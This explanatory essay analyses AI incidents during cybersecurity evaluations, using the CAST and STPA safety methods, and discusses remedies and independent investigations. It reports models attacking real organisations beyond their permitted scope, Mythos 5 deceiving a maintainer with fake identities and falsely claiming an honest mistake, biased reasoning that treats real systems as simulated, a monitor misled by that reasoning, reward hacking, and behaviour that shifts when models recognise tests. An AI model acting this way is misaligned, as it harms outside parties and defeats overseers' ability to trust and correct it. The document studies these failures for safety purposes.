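Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a test. The models received instructions to attack and a false statement about the internet, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. But the report said Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behavior.

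By September, the company had changed its mind on several points:

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A faulty test setup | A faulty test setup and misaligned models |
| The models' claim to be in a simulation | Arguably reasonable | Biased toward continuing the task |
| The research model's decision to stop | An encouraging sign | Possibly luck |
| Goals beyond the assigned task | None found | None found |

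The September report identified two forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies what the model is doing. Recklessness is continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models.

Some readers had reached a similar view sooner. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to the July report, argued that the research model should have realized at once that its new target was not part of the exercise, and that its failure to do so was evidence of misalignment.

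Seeking better evidence than the models' own statements, Anthropic's researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only three results, about 1%, as coming from real systems. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

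This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, and they had not seen the prompt's false statement about the internet. A model that had seen it had some reason to think a real website was a convincing fake.

The false statement cannot explain why the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though the prompt had not changed and the model had seen many more real systems. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers said that no operator would read the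 answer (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

When the researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually, unless the same reasoning leads it to continue every time.

The researchers also used tools that translate a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that the model was dealing with something real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The model may have had doubts it did not write down, but nobody has established that it was lying.

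### A CAST analysis of the incidents

Anthropic's reports do not use CAST. The following analysis is an original one, based on the facts they give.

The loss was damage to outside organizations' systems and data. The hazard was that a model instructed to attack could reach systems outside the exercise. The safety constraint was that the model must not act on those systems. The hazard existed from January or earlier until late July, and the companies had no working way to detect it, much like Google's engineers in the weeks before their 2021 outage.

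Anthropic was at the top of the control structure and decided which tests to run and under what conditions. Its unsafe control action was to start tests of unfiltered models without confirming that the environment was sealed. In its process model, the range was closed and the companies inside were fictional, so the tests seemed low-risk. Irregular built the environments and left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but does not explain what each had understood. An investigator would want to know who was responsible for checking the connection, and whether each company thought the other had done it.

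The prompt gave the model false feedback, and it described the environment when it should have set a limit. "You do not have internet access" is a statement about the world, so in STAMP's terms it belongs in the model's process model, where later evidence can contradict it. "You should not access the internet" is a limit on the control algorithm, and it would have remained valid when the connection turned out to be open. The new rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) call for the second wording.

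The network should have blocked outside traffic regardless of what anyone believed. Monitoring should have revealed that traffic was getting out, but Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The model was at the bottom and issued the commands that did the damage. In at least two incidents, it did so after its task had become impossible. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. It then tried to end the run with a command meant for that, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried seven more times.

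An engineer would recognize this as a safe command that never arrived. The simple repair is to give the model a working way to report a broken task and leave without penalty. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with that option, the model left in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This supports the July diagnosis, at least for that model. The new rules also require testers to confirm that each task can be solved.

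The analysis so far treats the model as a controller with bad information and no way out. If that fully explained its behavior, better information should have corrected it.

### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and running the models again from a chosen point. Another model simulated the responses of outside systems where necessary, so nobody was attacked. At one such point, Opus 4.7 had just found the real company's website:

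| What the researchers added | Any contact with the real site | Changing data, scanning or evading access controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the site belonged to an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already identified it as real 89% of the time when asked. But 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to enter the system, usually on the grounds that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers. Its process model was wrong about permission, and correcting that error largely corrected the behavior.

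Opus 4.7 had still been reckless, because it hardly ever checked. In the reruns, it questioned in its reasoning who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Yet whenever the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it conceded that its actions were not permitted, so it could work this out when prompted.

Mythos 5 responded differently. These are the results from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package:

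| What the researchers added | Reasoning said the target might be real | Acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |

When the model saw signs that a system was real, it mentioned them but acted the same way. In one rerun, it noted that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and continued anyway. Only a plain statement that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

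Anthropic trusts these reruns less than the models' reasoning and answers, because researchers have less experience interpreting reruns. But the reruns are better evidence of whether a false process model was the cause, because they measure what a model does after its information changes and do not depend on its being honest about its reasons. Their main weakness is that each one starts partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing what it was already doing.

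Anthropic tested for such momentum by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since, even though the reminder was still in the transcript. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

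### When a decision shapes the beliefs behind it

In STPA's control loop, the controller uses feedback to update its process model and uses that model to choose commands. Biased reasoning adds a connection in the other direction, because the controller's chosen course affects how it interprets the feedback.

Suppose a controller is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, then receives three independent clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of about 59%. A controller that interprets every clue as a sign of an elaborate simulation keeps that probability at 5%, however many clues it receives. Mythos 5 did something like this when security scanners installed its package and it mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

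In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%, which should have been high enough to matter. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less, although it had received no new evidence. Suppose that attacking a real company is 30 times as bad as finding the flag is good. The expected harm is then 1.5 times the benefit at 5%, so the model should stop, but only 0.6 times the benefit at 2%, so it can continue. The model backed away from admitting possible harm in this way in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

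This undermines the assumption that an analyst can distinguish a controller's process model from its control algorithm and inspect both. An analyst who starts with "the controller incorrectly believes the internet is simulated because" may have to finish with "it had already decided to publish the package". Mars Polar Lander also stored a false value and kept it, but the same added line of code repaired the fault whether engineers called it a bad process model or a bad rule. Here the distinction matters because the two models needed different repairs. Opus 4.7 needed accurate information about what it was allowed to do, while Mythos 5 needed a rule that made it stop when it was unsure, which better information would not have supplied.

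System safety engineers are familiar with similar behavior in organizations that have what Leveson calls a culture of denial. The usual remedy is an independent reviewer with no commitment to the plan. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 partly filled this role when they recognized most of the evidence as real, though copies of one model may share its mistakes.

A reviewer who reads the model's reasoning can adopt the same bias. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to the language model it used to monitor its own AI agents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated. When given only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor probably would have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written that it was causing harm. This suggests running a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigating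 any disagreement.

### How newer models behaved in a replica

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the problem. An automated auditor gave each model a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside organization.

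Mythos 5 did so in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12%, and the other four models ranged from 21% to 39%. As in Gray Swan's comparison, much of the difference must come from the models. The results also don't fit the July report's tentative suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately, because Mythos 5 did far worse than the older Opus 4.6.

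The percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often a deployed model faces an impossible task with unclear limits. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they had described something about the situation as fake, which was correct because the environment was a replica. The 31% could therefore include cases where a model correctly recognized a poor replica as well as cases of the kind of bias that caused the real incidents. The assumption that behavior in tests predicts behavior in use is hard to check when a model's actions depend on whether it thinks it is being tested.

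A second set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that the models could not complete without probing or breaking through the boundary of their test environment. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of its runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the problem also occurs outside exercises that call for hacking. Sonnet 4.6's rate does not fit Anthropic's summary that Mythos 5 did worse than every other released model in all the replications. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking.

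### How far training explains the behavior

An investigator using CAST would also ask how Mythos 5 came to reason this way. Anthropic examined the model's training and did not find a single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes Anthropic examined from five models, but they did not become more common during training, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged them consistently.

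In some training tasks, Mythos 5 used imitation websites, and flaws in the tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes guessed passwords or invented personal details, and wrote that this was acceptable because the site was fake. This happened in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, but Anthropic suspects that, more generally, a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain, because so much training takes place in simulations. This would resemble the case of the game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end.

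Anthropic also identified a decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first trained partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. The second version's training left out these tasks and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable.

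Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The experiment used only 12 simulated scenarios, but it is better evidence than the comparison of the two original versions, which also differed in their rewards.

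Choosing the second version was therefore an unsafe control action by the developers, and their process model explains it. They had weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy, little evidence that the tasks helped, and no test that combined signs of reality with an impossible task. Nobody chose biased reasoning, so the assumption that people wrote the controller's behavior still fails. But a human decision contributed to that reasoning, and an investigator could find that decision. The case also weakens the assumption that engineers can correct a flaw without changing unrelated behavior, because Anthropic hesitated to use the tasks partly out of worry about such side effects.

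Faulty rewards may have contributed too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model attacked the company in 38% of its runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This result shows that reward hacking in training can lead to serious intrusions, but not that it caused these four.

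### Whether isolation would have been enough

A system safety engineer would say that the tests should have been sealed. Anthropic agrees, writing that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would have worked equally well whether the model was misinformed, reckless or biased. It also doesn't require knowing what the model believed, a question that Anthropic's researchers still disagreed about after six weeks of research.

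Checking for open connections before each test is probably also the easier fix. If the check caught nine out of ten open connections, it would prevent about 90% of incidents of this kind, whichever model was running. In Anthropic's replica, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 reduced severely harmful runs by about 62%, and developing the better model took far more work than checking a connection.

Anthropic nevertheless says that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. This is defense in depth, which Bloomfield and Rushby apply to guards, except that Anthropic counts the learned component as a layer. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer, the environment's configuration. It has since added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It also requires testers to verify that the environment is isolated before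 every test and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

Developers have two good reasons not to rely on isolation alone. A capable model may escape, as OpenAI's models did from a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. Many agents are also useful only because they can reach real systems, so their developers can restrict that access but cannot remove it. For these agents, limits on permissions and independent filters must provide much of the protection that isolation provides in a test. Filters would probably have helped in the Claude incidents. Anthropic reports that the filters in its public products would have blocked the three it studied in depth, partly because they react to any instructions for an offensive exercise. For the same reason, Anthropic could not use them in these tests.

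Counting the model as a layer is a problem, though, because it may not fail independently of the other layers. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning would have failed because the model had failed. The ability that helps a model find an unexpected route to a flag may also help it find a gap in the isolation. Engineers should therefore welcome a better-behaved model but not count it as an independent safeguard.

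The engineering account explains why these intrusions were possible and how to prevent them in future tests, but not why Mythos 5 kept going in situations where some other models usually stopped. Developers need to know that if they intend to give such a model real access.

### METR's investigation

Almost all the evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case. It has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

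According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should examine what motives drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced those motives. These questions go beyond the test setup, and Anthropic has only partly answered them. METR's work may add the most about the early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has examined only briefly.

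As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on the four incidents, but it did include a related October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an earlier arrangement with less access, so their review is not an independent check of what happened in the seven runs.

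## A UK government test that gave AI agents internet access

The Claude models in the misconfigured tests reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access. In July 2026, agents used this access to target real people. AISI had not expected this, partly because developers train their models to stay within limits.

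### What the agents did in 122 runs

The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, with an existing one. Each agent had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise inside a range. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. As in Anthropic's tests, the models ran without their developers' filters against hacking.

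UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic counts nine runs out of 43. The figures agree, because Anthropic counts only the runs of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
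| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent first tried permitted methods. When they failed, it chose a public software project without properly checking whether the project was connected to its target. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent said it had made an honest mistake and tried again. It stopped only when its run reached the maximum length.

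The maintainer never approved the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. But it writes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The rate of 21% (nine of 43 runs) may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 begins such behavior unprompted. An analyst drawing the control structure would probably have shown no connection between the runs, but the open internet allowed one run to affect another.

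### Flaws in the test's design

Some tasks seemed to have no permitted solution, because their instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. The institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

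The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that missing monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents. The incidents otherwise differed, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from containment, while Anthropic's and Meta's tests had been connected to the internet by accident.

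The agents also had no specific instruction against deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. The institute writes that it had not been clear such instructions were necessary "when using models with alignment training", training meant to make a model act as people intend.

The design depended on this assumption about a controller. In STPA, an analyst would start from the hazard that an agent acts on people or systems outside the exercise. The agent can send messages, so one unsafe control action is sending a deceptive message to a stranger. The analyst would then look for what enforces the constraint against this. The instructions did not mention such messages, the network allowed them, and no one was watching. Only the model's training, which another organization had carried out, was left to enforce the constraint. The analyst would next ask for evidence that the training would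 work here.

Some of the available evidence pointed the other way. On 22 July, three days before the first unsanctioned action, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models the institute had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Cheating in an exercise is less serious than deceiving a stranger, but the results showed that training did not reliably keep models within the rules of such tasks.

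The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledges it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Leveson recommends recording assumptions and checking them periodically to prevent this kind of lapse. STPA would not have guaranteed a better design, because someone would still have had to think of strangers as people an agent might approach. But an analyst can find out whom a message could reach without knowing what the model learned.

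### What happened when the institute recreated the attack

The institute and Anthropic published separate reviews on 23 October 2026. They shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. In the institute's review, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

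With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. They put this section in a summary, not in the opening prompt. The original test had no such instruction, and including one would probably have helped a great deal, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard alone.

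The original summary described real people as "personas", so the model received an earlier mistake as an established fact. Mars Polar Lander's software similarly kept a false touchdown signal. The researchers replaced the "personas" wording in all their experiments, so it does not explain why Mythos 5 continued.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all Claude. An engineer who inspected a model's process model by asking it questions could still get correct answers and wrongly conclude that its commands would be safe.

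The researchers also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a well-designed exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack.

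Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The arguments also all favored continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no training data to check this against.

### Better training or awareness of the test

To find out how common the behavior was, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, several times each. Every scenario began after earlier attempts at the task had failed. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

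| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
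| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have tried. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, but the institute cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested.

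Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can help. In its earlier experiment, a copy of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks where it had to accept failure showed less biased reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from training. The newer models mostly said they stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which also fits Anthropic's explanation.

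The institute's evidence of test awareness comes from what the models wrote. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. In the recreated scenario, models that recognized such a test generally did not carry out the attack. Awareness and good behavior therefore increased together, and this comparison does not show whether greater awareness caused the improvement.

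A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognizes a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, its attack rate is

60% × (1 − *a*)

For this to equal Opus 5's 1%, the model would have to recognize about 98% of the tests, or 99.5% to reach Mythos 5.1's 0.3%.

Figures from a different set of tests are much lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares Anthropic's automated audits of four models. The audits used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.1 had recognized only 35% of the institute's scenarios, awareness alone would have cut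 the attack rate from 60% to 39%.

Recognizing the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, unless the institute's scenarios were much easier to recognize than Anthropic's audits. They may have been, since all 100 tested the same kind of misconduct. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about whether awareness of being tested makes behavior better or worse, or by how much. Correcting an attack rate for awareness requires knowing both.

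The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the attack rate fell by more than 99% in the institute's scenarios, but the share of runs with severe harm fell by only about 60% in the replica that Anthropic built after its own incidents. Anthropic counted a wider range of harms and used an auditor that tried to provoke them, so both results may be accurate. But the 0.3% is not a general rate of misconduct for Mythos 5.1.

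An experiment that changes only the model's awareness of being tested could help settle the dispute. Researchers could try to suppress the internal signs of that awareness and see whether the attacks return. It would be easier, but less reliable, to compare runs where the model mentioned a test with runs where it did not, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no one to be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. The institute still recommends taking such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 also described a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found models showing awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal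 use.

### How recognizing a test differs from meeting a new road

System safety engineers already expect a learned component to behave differently outside the conditions of its tests. The car in Tempe, for example, encountered a woman crossing the road where its software made no allowance for pedestrians. Engineers can describe such a situation, stage it on a track with a dummy and see what the car does, then repeat the test if they fit a new sensor. The car responds the same way whether or not anyone is checking its performance, so a test with the right conditions predicts what it will do on the road.

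If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, engineers cannot fix the test by adding the missing condition, because that condition is the absence of a test. More runs don't help either. A thousand runs without an attack would be evidence of how the model behaves when it recognizes a test, but not of how it behaves in use.

Suppose the clinic's trained door controller lost points for closing too hard only while an inspector with a clipboard stood nearby. It might learn to close gently near clipboards and hard everywhere else. It would then pass every inspection without anything like a wish to deceive. The inspector could leave the clipboard behind, but the controller might respond to some other sign of an inspection, such as a person standing in the doorway for no apparent reason. A hidden camera would be better because it records the door in ordinary use.

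For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the camera is monitoring during real work, but developers then discover a dangerous tendency only when the model can already do damage. More realistic tests are safer, but they have to improve as models get better at recognizing them. Developers can also train models to behave the same way in tests and in real work. As cheema notes, Anthropic's written principles for Claude include this goal, and if it were achieved, models' ability to recognize tests would be harmless. Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

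In STPA terms, the developer's process model may represent the AI model as safe because the developer's feedback comes only from tests the AI model recognizes. Developers can't use STPA to determine whether this has happened, but the method favors safeguards that work either way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

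### METR's questions and the questions of CAST

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators can look for the motives METR asks about without deciding whether a model wants anything. They can check which result the model's behavior keeps moving toward when conditions change.

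Applied to the UK incident, CAST and METR's proposal lead to different lines of inquiry:

| Subject | CAST | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Why did the institute still consider it acceptable? | Which safeguards were active? |
| Delay in discovery | What feedback did the institute's staff have during the runs? | Did the agent try to deceive people? |
| The agent's decisions | What information did it have, and how did it use it? | How did its reasoning change, and would it have done something worse? |
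| Training | What did the developer decide, and on what evidence? | Which training runs reinforced the behavior? |
| Repairs | Which controls and feedback were missing? | Would the planned changes remove the cause? |

An investigator who asked only METR's questions, as The Decoder describes them, could miss why the institute's managers had not reconsidered internet access and how the faulty instructions had passed review. The investigation might lead to a better model, but the next evaluator could still give another model the same access. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and added that talk of AI going rogue can obscure the human decisions behind an incident.

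An investigator using CAST would identify those decisions but could miss why the models differed. Five other models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs of the same exercise. The investigator would record that Mythos 5 had a flawed control algorithm and could examine Anthropic's decisions about its training, but CAST has no procedure for finding out which training produced the flaw. Questioning Mythos 5 as if it were a human operator would also have misled the investigator, because the model could give the right answer about an attack and then carry it out.

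METR's proposal would fill this gap by giving investigators access to the models, full transcripts, staff and training data. They could search the data for similar incidents, or remove part of it, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing such behavior and still have not managed it.

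Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and the one that followed the break-in at Hugging Face was much narrower. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the investigators' account reproduced by beSpacific (2026). Redwood Research adds that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and that METR took no payment. The investigation covered what the agents did and wrote. It excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, which left much of METR's and CAST's lists unanswered.

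The UK institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for another independent review. The transcripts can help METR reconstruct how Mythos 5 behaved, but METR would also need training data from Anthropic to trace that behavior to particular training runs.
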